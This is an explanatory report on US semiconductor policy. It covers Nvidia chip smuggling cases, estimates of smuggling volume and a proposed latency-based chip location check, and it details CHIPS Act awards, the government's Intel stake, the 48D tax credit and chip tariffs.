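In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas-run investigation into a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

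The announcement came on the same day as Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China. Hsu's shipments remained illegal because he had no licence, but the policy change gives defence lawyers an obvious argument at sentencing, since the government can hardly call the chip too dangerous for any Chinese buyer.

### The Super Micro case

The Justice Department announced a much larger case in March 2026 in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a former sales manager there; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a former contractor.

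On December 8, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. They allege that Shao, Liaw and Chang conspired to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips to China. All three face charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

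Sun pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process.

### What prosecutors and Megaspeed say

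The new indictment is the most direct link so far between alleged smuggling and Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the Huang scandal. Prosecutors say Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. They also say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. On December 9 the company denied ever employing Shao or authorising him to act for it, and threatened to sue him for using its name, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed distances itself from Chinese CEO accused in scheme* (2026).

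The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore that June, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). House Democrats have asked Lutnick whether anyone halted the Commerce Department's inquiry.

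Megaspeed drew a different conclusion from the inspections, saying in a December 2025 statement that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had visited its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia said in November 2026 that investigators had the year before "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the smuggling claims, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In early December, however, Nvidia told regulators it would delay its quarterly report while it examined possible export violations.

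Clean inspections would not rule out the scheme that prosecutors describe. An inspector can count the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, but servers that Shao's companies ordered on its behalf might never have appeared in Megaspeed's inventory. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census will also miss any such servers unless the firm traces orders that other companies placed.

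Singapore is also investigating possible corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. Malaysia is investigating whether companies lawfully re-exported any chips they had imported, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026).

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers based this on public evidence, including news investigations and sellers' offers, but they also had to judge how much smuggling had left no public trace, and that judgement accounts for much of the range.

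Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used evidence about chips diverted through intermediaries and about the resale market in China. The earlier estimate counts chips smuggled in one year, while Epoch AI's covers several years and gives newer chips more weight, so a B200 counts as more than two H100s.

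In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews. That period was unusual because Chinese companies had just lost their best legal option.

Court cases provide a rough check on these estimates. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Congress that Justice Department actions had revealed billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips. If a server with eight chips cost $300,000 to $500,000, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would have bought 40,000 to 67,000 chips. This one alleged scheme would then involve several times the think tank's lower figure, though some of the dealings took place in 2025 and prosecutors have not yet proved the case. The lower estimates now look less likely than they did in 2025,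 while the upper ones remain hard to test because court records do not include undetected smuggling.

### Timing a chip's reply

In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a way to check a chip's location. The method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
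2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and stops the timer.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The calculation is:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

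Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends its request, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, that range covers all of peninsular Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland.

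The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km, because cables rarely run straight and both the network and the signature take time. If these delays took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the limit would be 600 km. The server should not subtract them, though, because someone trying to cheat could find a faster route. A cautious operator might assume a radio link, which carries signals about 50% faster than fibre. That would widen the circle to 1,500 km, which still would not reach Hainan.

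A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location. A chip in Johor with a poor connection might take 40 milliseconds to reply, which is consistent with any distance up to 4,000 km, a range that covers much of China. The owner would then need to fix the connection or accept an inspection.

The method also depends on where the servers are. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server in the city would have to receive a chip's reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip was not in China. Ordinary network delays could take up most of that time. Several servers in different directions would narrow the area, but locations near the border would still be difficult to verify.

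A smuggler could not beat the test by placing a relay near the server, because the relay would still have to wait for the real chip to respond. Copying the secret key out of the chip would defeat the test, so it is secure only if the hardware protects the key.

### What location checks add

A location check does not show who is using a chip. If ByteDance rents servers in Malaysia, they will all pass. The check also cannot find a chip that its owner has disconnected, although BIS would have a reason to ask where the chip is if it failed to respond for a long time.

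| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Which chips are in a building, and sometimes how the owner uses them | Covers few sites, and the chips can leave afterwards |
| Inventory report | Which chips the owner claims to have, by serial number | A dishonest owner can invent the answers |
| Timed reply | That a particular chip is within a certain distance | Cannot identify the user or locate a disconnected chip |

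BIS typically carries out around a thousand or more end-use checks a year across all types of goods, so it cannot visit every AI data centre regularly. Inspectors can also be fooled. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case alleged in the March indictment that the defendants had displayed non-working replica servers to hide that the real ones were gone. A location check would probably have exposed this, because a replica has no working chip to sign a reply.

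Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also hidden tracking devices in some server shipments. The devices can show where a suspicious shipment ends up, but anyone who finds one can remove it.

A hundred servers for location checks, at $500 a month each, would cost $600,000 a year, not much more than a single eight-chip AI server. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already contain keys that let customers verify a chip's identity, so the checks might need only new software. The larger costs would come from securing that software and investigating failed checks. If 1% of a million chips failed to respond, someone would have to account for 10,000 chips. BIS could make this manageable by grouping chips by site and requiring the exporter to investigate first.

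### Whether Nvidia can do it

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when asked about this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review report.

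Nvidia has already built part of what such a system would need. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia introduced it as optional software and would not tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling. Smugglers would not install an optional tool, though it helps honest companies find missing hardware.

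Foster and the association may partly be talking about different things. Getting a location from a cooperative customer is easy, but it is much harder to get one from an uncooperative owner who controls the building, the network and the server, and who may have paid millions of dollars for the chips. The association also represents companies whose chips may lack Nvidia's security features. Still, the method being "untested" is a reason to run a trial, not to think it cannot work, and the physics behind it is simple. Foster's account is second-hand, but it fits with what Nvidia has released.

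### The backdoor objection

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that built-in remote controls would give hackers and hostile governments something to exploit, a concern many security engineers share. A flaw in software required on every AI chip could affect legitimate users, such as hospitals and banks.

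Supporters of location checks reply that the timed method requires no remote control. The chip only has to sign a random number, so the server doesn't need to see the customer's data or be able to switch the chip off. Outside experts could inspect the code, and customers could monitor what it sends. Privacy is a smaller concern for a data centre than for a phone, since companies often announce where they are building. But regular replies could reveal when a company moves its chips or turns them off. Military sites may not allow any outside connection, in which case they would need inspections instead.

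These assurances apply only to the system now under discussion. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. A chip that needs permission to work is much closer to what Beijing says it fears. Chinese companies that can legally buy American chips would have another reason to choose Huawei's, and buyers in other countries might worry that Washington would cut them off in a dispute unrelated to smuggling.

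## How CHIPS Act money is awarded and what the government receives

While export rules limit who can buy AI chips, the CHIPS Act tries to increase American production by paying companies to build factories. At first, companies received their grants as they completed agreed stages of a project. Since August 2025, the government has also taken shares in many of the companies it funds. It also dropped the requirement to complete the remaining stages for Intel, which had won the largest grant.

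### From application to payment

The Commerce Department begins by publishing a notice of funding opportunity, which describes the projects it will consider and how it will judge them. The first notice, in February 2023, covered chip factories and packaging plants. A second, that September, covered smaller projects to make materials or equipment. The department reopened it in October 2025 to such projects of any size. Officials chose the first 40 projects from 103 applications, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

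Officials give the most weight to a project's effect on the economy and national security, so a factory for a type of chip that comes mostly from Asia would rate well. They also consider likely customers, the company's finances and the progress of its construction plans.

If officials favour a project, the department offers preliminary terms, which bind neither side. It then negotiates the contract and checks the project further. Officials may visit the site, interview potential customers or hire consultants to test the company's claims. The amount can still change. Samsung's preliminary terms in April 2024 offered up to $6.4 billion, but its final award that December was $4.745 billion because the company had scaled back its plans.

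The department tries to pay just enough to make a project worth building, after counting the federal tax credit and any state or local aid. Its grants and loans cover a median of 14.2% of projects' expected capital costs. At that rate, a $20 billion factory would get $2.84 billion, just under the act's usual limit of $3 billion per project.

A company can win a larger grant by understating the profit it expects. To discourage this, the Commerce Department negotiated "upside sharing" terms for 27 of the first 40 projects. These terms give the government part of any profit above a set threshold. The median threshold was $7.7 billion and the median share was 22%. The department set the thresholds well above projected profits and generally does not expect to collect.

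After signing the contract, the company spends its own money, and the department reimburses it when it reaches milestones such as installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes three kinds of deadline. Suppose a company expects to finish a building in 2027, has a 2028 due date for it and must complete the whole project by 2031. If it finishes the building in 2028, it has missed its expected date but still gets paid. If it finishes in 2029, it loses the payment for the building. If the project is still incomplete after 2031, the government can demand back what it has already paid.

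### Announced, obligated and paid

Press releases often add together money that has been announced, obligated, and paid. Announced money may appear only in a nonbinding agreement. The government obligates money when it signs a contract committing it to pay if the company meets the terms. Money counts as paid once the company has received it.

| Stage | Latest totals |
|---|---|
| Announced, with no final award | About $2.9 billion from research funds, in preliminary awards since September 2025 |
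| Obligated | $31.7 billion in factory grants to 24 companies by July 15, 2026, plus $6.8 billion in loans |
| Paid | $13.1 billion in factory grants by April 2026 |

Some factory projects also have only preliminary agreements, which don't guarantee funding. In January 2025, there were 18 of these at 12 companies, according to the Congressional Research Service, though a few have since become final. Wolfspeed, a maker of power chips, signed preliminary terms for $750 million in October 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in June 2025 without having received any of the money.

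Intel has received $7.865 billion, or 60% of the factory money paid so far. By April 2026, the department had paid other companies about $5.2 billion, or 22% of the $23.3 billion it had awarded them. That share is low mostly because factories take a long time to build. By then, 11 companies had received payments for 24 milestones, all of which were met on time. Another 125 milestones were in progress, nine of them past the company's expected completion date.

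### The largest awards for AI computing

Six companies that make or package the processors and memory used in AI received about 88% of the grants and loans that the department had awarded by July 2025.

| Company | Grants | Loans | What the money supports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $6.565 billion | $5 billion | Three plants for advanced processors in Phoenix, Arizona | Department certified the first plant complete in June 2025 |
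| Samsung | $4.745 billion | None | Processor plants and research in Taylor and Austin, Texas | Final award, with payment by milestone |
| Intel | $7.865 billion | None | Processor manufacturing and packaging in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon | Fully paid, with remaining milestones removed |
| Micron | $6.44 billion | None | Memory plants in Idaho, New York and Virginia | Final award, with some dates apparently moved |
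| SK Hynix | $458 million | $500 million | A plant in Indiana to package HBM | Final award, with payment by milestone |
| Amkor | $407 million | None | A packaging plant in Peoria, Arizona | Final award, with payment by milestone |

TSMC had started building its first Phoenix plant before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, so the $2.9 billion award for that plant cannot have caused the original decision to build it. GAO also describes an unnamed company that postponed two projects by two years to add a third that would open sooner. The description fits Micron, which delayed its New York plants and added a second plant in Idaho.

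### The China guardrails

The CHIPS guardrails limit how much a company that receives CHIPS Act money can expand in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the Commerce Department's September 2023 rule, a recipient agrees not to build a new chip factory in these countries for ten years from its award. It also may not add space or production lines that raise an existing plant's capacity by more than 5%.

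The limits are looser for older chips, which for processors generally means the 28-nanometre generation and earlier. A recipient can expand an existing plant for such chips by up to 10%, or build a new one if at least 85% of its output goes into products used in the host country.

A separate guardrail restricts joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign organisations, including companies on the Entity List, when the technology raises national security concerns. The government can demand the full award back if a company breaks either guardrail. If the breach is a prohibited expansion, the government first gives the company a chance to cancel the deal.

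These rules apply to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, all of which own factories in China. If SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi could process 2 million wafers a year, the 5% limit would let it add space for 100,000 more. The limit counts wafers, so installing newer machines that fit more memory onto each wafer would not break it. But SK Hynix needs BIS's permission to bring in advanced American machines, so the two sets of controls cover some of each other's gaps.

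The threat of repayment deters some companies more than others. TSMC would have to return up to $6.6 billion in grants, but SK Hynix would lose only $458 million, a small sum compared with the cost of a large memory factory. The tax credit carries a similar penalty, which adds to the deterrent.

### How Washington came to own part of Intel

By March 2025, Intel had received about $2.2 billion of its CHIPS grant. The rest was on hold while the Trump administration was renegotiating CHIPS awards. Some Commerce Department officials had questioned whether to fund a "failing incumbent", according to China Money Network's *Intel’s China Ties Drew Trump’s Scrutiny as CHIPS Funds Were Held* (2026). In August, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met Trump on August 11 and promised to give up his Chinese holdings.

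Eleven days later, Intel announced that the government would pay $8.87 billion for a 9.9% stake, buying 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each. The government used money it had already promised to Intel. Manufacturing Dive traced $5.7 billion to unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion to Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

The stake gives the government little formal control. The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on matters that need shareholder approval. It also received a five-year warrant that lets it buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%. GovConWire reported that the deal also removed the profit-sharing and repayment terms attached to Intel's earlier grants.

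| Date | Share price | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, at the agreed price | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| June 22, 2026, Intel's record close | $140.94 | $61 billion |
| July 15, 2026 | $102.99 | $44.6 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion |

Phillips (2026) put the government's paper gain in November at about $15.5 billion in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. The government would have to sell to realize this gain, and selling 433 million Intel shares quickly would probably push the price down.

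When the government took shares in Intel, it gave up the chance to withhold the remaining $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants. Under the old contract, Intel would have received that money only by meeting its milestones. Trump said the United States had paid nothing for the shares, which is true only in the sense that the government had already promised the money.

### What Intel no longer has to do

The August 2025 amendment removed every milestone that Intel had not yet reached. Under it, each project counted as complete once Intel had spent the full value of its grants on eligible costs. Intel had already done so, so the Commerce Department treated all six projects as complete on the day of the amendment. One of them is a site in Ohio with a $1.5 billion award, although Intel had said earlier that year that its first factory there would not open before 2030. According to GAO, Intel no longer has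 to report progress on the removed milestones.

The case for this change is that Intel was short of cash and needed the money before its factories were finished. Grants that the government could take back may also have worried private investors. But owning shares does not let the government require Intel to build anything. A shareholder may gain if a company cancels an unprofitable factory, and the original grant was meant to prevent such cancellations.

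### Natcast and the research money

The Commerce Department was to spend most of its $11 billion for chip research on the National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities could share expensive equipment. The Biden administration gave a new nonprofit called Natcast $7.4 billion to run the center.

Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions as members. It awarded $825 million for an EUV lithography research facility in New York. It also planned an Arizona facility where members could test new materials and devices before full production.

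In August 2025, the Commerce Department told Natcast that the agreement between them was void. It relied on the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars an agency from creating or acquiring a corporation to act as a government agency unless Congress has specifically authorised it. The Justice Department concluded that Commerce had in effect created Natcast by arranging the selection of its board, and that Natcast was doing an agency's work. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed that September.

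The statute calls for a "public-private consortium", so Natcast's supporters can argue that some outside organisation had to be involved, but that requirement does not necessarily authorise an agency to create a corporation to run the consortium. The Justice Department first approved the arrangement, then said its opinion contained errors. Even if the second opinion is correct, it does not explain why the Commerce Department had no detailed plan for a replacement. GAO found that at least two years of planning were lost in the change, which also led to $64.1 million in closing costs.

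The department also cancelled a $285 million institute for computer models of chip production and one of three $100 million packaging awards. In total, it cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards. It had spent only about $507 million of the $11 billion, mostly on NIST's own research.

In April 2026, the department announced that it would run the technology centre itself. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026) invited companies to seek government investment, and GAO notes that they would not have to spend the money on a particular research project. The department has agreed to produce a plan and timeline for meeting the law's research requirements, as GAO recommended.

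### Shares in smaller companies

Much of the new research money is going to individual companies in exchange for shares. In December 2025, NIST announced the first such plan, for xLight, a start-up building a laser that could provide a more powerful light source for EUV lithography. Its executive chairman is Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Take $150 Million Stake in Chip Startup Led by Gelsinger* (2025). The Department of Commerce (2026) signed the final $150 million award on June 2.

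| Recipient | Government money | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLight | $150 million, research | Light source for EUV lithography | Final |
| SandboxAQ | $500 million, research | Using AI to find materials for chipmaking | Final |
| I-Pulse | $250 million, research | Chips for harsh environments | Final |
| Seven suppliers of computing technology | $874 million, research | Optical links, memory, packaging and other parts | Letters of intent |
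| Nine quantum computing awards | About $2 billion, research | Quantum computing | Preliminary |
| USA Rare Earth | $277 million grant and $1.3 billion loan, factories | Minerals and magnets | Final |
| Crucible Metals | $210 million, factories | A metal refinery | Final |
| Vulcan Elements | $50 million, factories | Magnets | Final |

The government usually describes its stakes as minority and non-controlling, as NIST (2026) did for SandboxAQ. USA Rare Earth gave the government shares worth $277 million, the full amount of its grant, and warrants worth about $302 million in exchange for its loan. The exact terms of most other deals are confidential.

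The Department of Commerce (2026) announced the seven computing letters on July 29. The largest would give GlobalFoundries up to $300 million to develop optical connections that sit beside AI processors and move data using less energy. The company would have to give up shares in return, which it did not do for the almost $1.6 billion in factory grants it won earlier.

These companies may produce important technology, but their research may not be open to others as Natcast's facilities would have been. xLight plans to build its prototype at the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York, the site chosen for Natcast's EUV facility.

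### Whether the law permits shares

The CHIPS factory programme lets the Commerce Department provide direct funding, loans and loan guarantees, but does not list the purchase of shares. Since an agency can spend money only in ways that Congress allows, critics can argue that the department cannot use the programme's money to buy shares. Congress specifically required an investment fund for start-ups in the research programme, which supports their reading.

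The government can answer that another section of the law lets the commerce secretary make agreements on any terms the secretary considers appropriate. It can describe the Intel payment as direct funding, with shares as one of the conditions. The upside-sharing agreements are a precedent, since the Biden administration also claimed part of companies' future profits without an explicit instruction from Congress. But officials used a share of unexpectedly high profits to help set the size of a grant, while Intel's shares replaced the conditions of a grant that officials had already set.

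Stakes bought with research money have a firmer legal basis because the law requires an investment fund. But Congress told the department to set up that fund in partnership with the private sector, and GAO found that the department had not done so.

Removing Intel's milestones raises a separate legal question. The statute requires target dates for starting and completing projects, with possible repayment if a company misses them. The department nominally met this requirement by redefining completion as spending money, but a court could find that Congress meant a finished factory.

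A lawsuit by Intel shareholder Richard Paisner may test some of these points. Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) shows that he sued Intel, its directors, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department. The defendants all asked a federal judge in Delaware to dismiss the case, and the judge was due to hear arguments on December 10, 2026. The judge could dismiss it on procedural grounds without deciding whether the department may own shares.

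### Public profit and political pressure

Supporters of government stakes say taxpayers should share in the success of companies they help. Under the original contract, taxpayers would have received almost none of the gain from the rise in Intel's share price. The $15.5 billion paper gain is more than the department had paid in factory grants to all companies combined by April 2026.

One successful investment does not show that the policy will usually make money. Intel's shares fell 60% in less than five months in 2026, and many of the newer recipients are start-ups with unproven technology. Seeking a financial return can also draw money away from factories that improve security but earn little. *特朗普政府被曝施压英特尔交出股权，美国未付费获得10%股份* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a former Commerce official said the department now cared less about job creation and competitiveness than about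 whether a company would repay the government in cash.

The strongest evidence of political pressure comes from Intel's records, which the lawsuit made public. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Board minutes described the proposed economic terms as unattractive in their current form, and the directors approved the deal two days later.

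Paisner alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can improve an offer it does not feel free to reject. The government was in a strong position because it was holding billions of dollars Intel needed, and the president had just called for Intel's chief executive to resign.

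The administration pressed Intel in this way before it owned any shares, so it already had influence without the stake. Owning shares also gives it a financial reason to favour Intel. The Commerce Department decides export licences and manages the awards of TSMC and Samsung, which compete with Intel for foundry customers. Shapiro told Intel to consider the value of the administration's support, including with customers.

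Nvidia, which needs BIS licences to sell its best permitted chips in China, completed a $5 billion purchase of Intel shares in December 2025. It may have had sound business reasons, and no public evidence shows that the government required the purchase. But rivals and investors cannot easily tell whether a company is dealing with Intel on merit or to please its regulator. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by moving its Intel shares to an independent manager with no role in licences or awards.

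### Where to find awards and changes

NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards* lists factory awards and marks those that are still proposals, such as the $50 million proposed for Coherent in Texas. The appendix to NIST's *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success* describes what each early award supports. NIST announces the newer research deals in press releases. The federal database USAspending.gov separates money the government has obligated from money it has paid.

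Amendments are harder to follow. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the department changed its agreements with 14 companies, sometimes removing requirements to provide employee childcare. GAO summarises the changes but withholds some company names and share terms as confidential. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose important agreements to investors, and Intel's filings contain the main terms of its deal.

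## The chip investment tax credit and semiconductor tariffs

Any eligible company that builds a qualifying factory in the United States can claim the Section 48D tax credit, whereas the Commerce Department chooses which companies receive CHIPS grants. The law sets no limit on the total amount of credits that companies can claim. The credit lowers the cost of making chips in the United States, and tariffs make imported chips more expensive.

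### What qualifies

The credit covers buildings and equipment at factories that mainly make chips or chipmaking machines. The IRS's *Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit Rules Under Sections 48D and 50* (2024) count wafer production, chip fabrication and packaging as chip manufacturing. A factory passes the "mainly" test if these activities make up more than 50% of its potential output, measured by cost, revenue or units.

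Offices don't qualify for the credit, and neither do factories that only supply materials, such as purified silicon or gases. A chemical company can't claim the credit for a plant five miles from a chip factory, but it can claim it for storage tanks it owns next door to the factory. The credit extends beyond advanced chips, and one of the IRS's examples of a qualifying business makes wafers for solar panels.

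### How a $10 billion factory earns $3.5 billion

The credit was originally 25% of qualifying investment. The July 2025 tax law raised it to 35% for property that companies put into service after December 31, 2025. A company that opens a factory in 2026 with $10 billion of qualifying costs therefore gets $3.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion. The higher rate applies even if construction began years earlier, so some companies received an extra 10% of their qualifying costs for factories they had already decided to build.

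A company with a $3.5 billion credit can receive the full amount even if it owes less than that in tax. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§48D Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, lets it treat the credit as tax it has already paid. If it owes $1.2 billion for the year, the government sends it the other $2.3 billion. The company must first register with the IRS, and it normally gets the money only after it has built the factory and filed its tax return, though it can elect to claim the credit on some spending during construction.

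If the IRS found that the company had spent $500 million of the $10 billion on offices, the company would have to repay $175 million in overclaimed credit. It would also owe a 20% penalty of $35 million unless it had a reasonable excuse.

The credit is worth less than $3.5 billion in the long run because the company can't deduct the part of the cost that the credit covers from its profits. At the 21% corporate tax rate, losing $3.5 billion of deductions adds $735 million to its later tax bills.

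### The cost to the Treasury

The credit probably costs more than the factory grants, of which the Commerce Department had awarded $31.7 billion by July 2026. House Ways and Means Republicans' *CHIPS Subsidy Plan Fails to Address Broader Challenge of Competition with China* (2022) put the credit's cost at $24 billion, less than half the $52 billion in direct funding. Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies, later estimated $40 billion to $50 billion at the 25% rate. At 35%, the credit would cost $56 billion to $70 billion for the same investment, although factories that opened before 2026 got the lower rate.

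The final cost could be much higher. In the *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (May 2026), industry groups attributed more than $640 billion of investment in 140 projects to the tax credit. If all of that qualified at 35%, the government would pay $224 billion. That is an upper limit, because companies may never build some of these projects and not all of their costs would qualify. The credit also did not cause all of this investment. TSMC, for example, started building in Arizona before the credit existed.

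The public can't check these figures company by company because tax returns are confidential. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Implementing Industrial Policy* describes a tradeoff in which tax credits reach companies faster than grants, but even most members of Congress can't see who receives them.

### What counts as starting by the end of 2026

A company can't claim the credit for property whose construction begins after December 31, 2026. It can meet the deadline in either of two ways, as long as it then continues to make progress on the project.

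1. **Begin significant physical work.** Digging the foundations or pouring concrete counts, and there is no minimum amount. Work elsewhere also counts if a supplier is building custom equipment under a binding contract. Design, financing, permits and clearing the site don't count.
2. **Spend at least 5% of the total cost.** For a $10 billion factory, that is $500 million. If the cost later rises to $12.5 billion, the same $500 million is only 4%, and part of the project could lose the credit.

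The deadline is less strict than it looks for a company with a large site. The IRS treats several factories as a single project if they share an owner and at least two other links, such as adjoining land or a common electricity supply. In one IRS example, installing equipment in one of three planned factories counts as starting all three. A project that began in 2026 can generally meet the continuity requirement automatically if it opens by the end of 2036. The government could therefore pay this credit for another decade even if Congress never extends it.

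In early December 2026, President Trump and business leaders broke ground on a major expansion of TSMC's Arizona site, according to the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). Under IRS rules, the ceremony wouldn't count as the start of construction, but excavation before January 1 would. The new buildings might also count as part of a project that TSMC had already started. A newcomer with no site couldn't begin excavation or rely on an earlier project in this way.

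### Bills to extend the credit

The 2025 tax law raised the credit's rate but did not change its deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3204* (2025), which Representative Claudia Tenney had introduced that May, would raise the rate and move the deadline to the end of 2030. Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* describes two other bills with support from both parties. The SEMI Investment Act would make factories that produce chip materials eligible for the credit, and its House version would extend the credit through 2031. The Semiconductor Superiority Act would clarify that companies can claim the credit for making chips in space, a question the IRS declined to settle.

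Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, promised in August to work to extend the credit. The committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* warned that without an extension, making chips in the United States would cost more. That warning is fair for new projects, but much less so for those already under way.

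Congress had not extended the credit by November 12, when Michel (2026) of the Cato Institute urged it, in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, to let the credit lapse. Michel called this the easiest way to stop subsidising data centres and the AI build-out. But the credit supports data centres only indirectly, through the chips they buy. OpenAI had asked the White House to make data centres themselves eligible, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025).

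Congress could extend the credit in the year-end package. On December 3, Senate leaders took a first step towards combining temporary government funding with the defence bill and other priorities (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3 will expire. The next Congress could revive the credit retroactively, but a company deciding whether to build can't rely on that.

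### Repayment for expanding in China

A company must repay the credit if it significantly expands chip production in China or another country of concern within ten years of putting the subsidised property into service. It can keep the credit if it cancels the expansion within 45 days of the government's notice. The IRS aligned its definitions with the CHIPS guardrails, including their looser treatment of older chips.

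Each piece of property has its own ten-year period. If a company installed machines in 2027 and more in 2030, then made a prohibited expansion in 2038, it would lose only the credit for the 2030 machines.

For some companies, this is a bigger deterrent than the grant guardrails. SK Hynix announced a $3.87 billion packaging plant in Indiana. If the whole cost qualified, its credit would be about $1.35 billion, nearly three times its $458 million grant.

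### The Section 232 finding and the January duty

The Commerce Department began investigating chip imports under Section 232 in April 2025 and sent its report to the president on December 22. The department found that imports of chips and chipmaking equipment threatened national security. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, the department also found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

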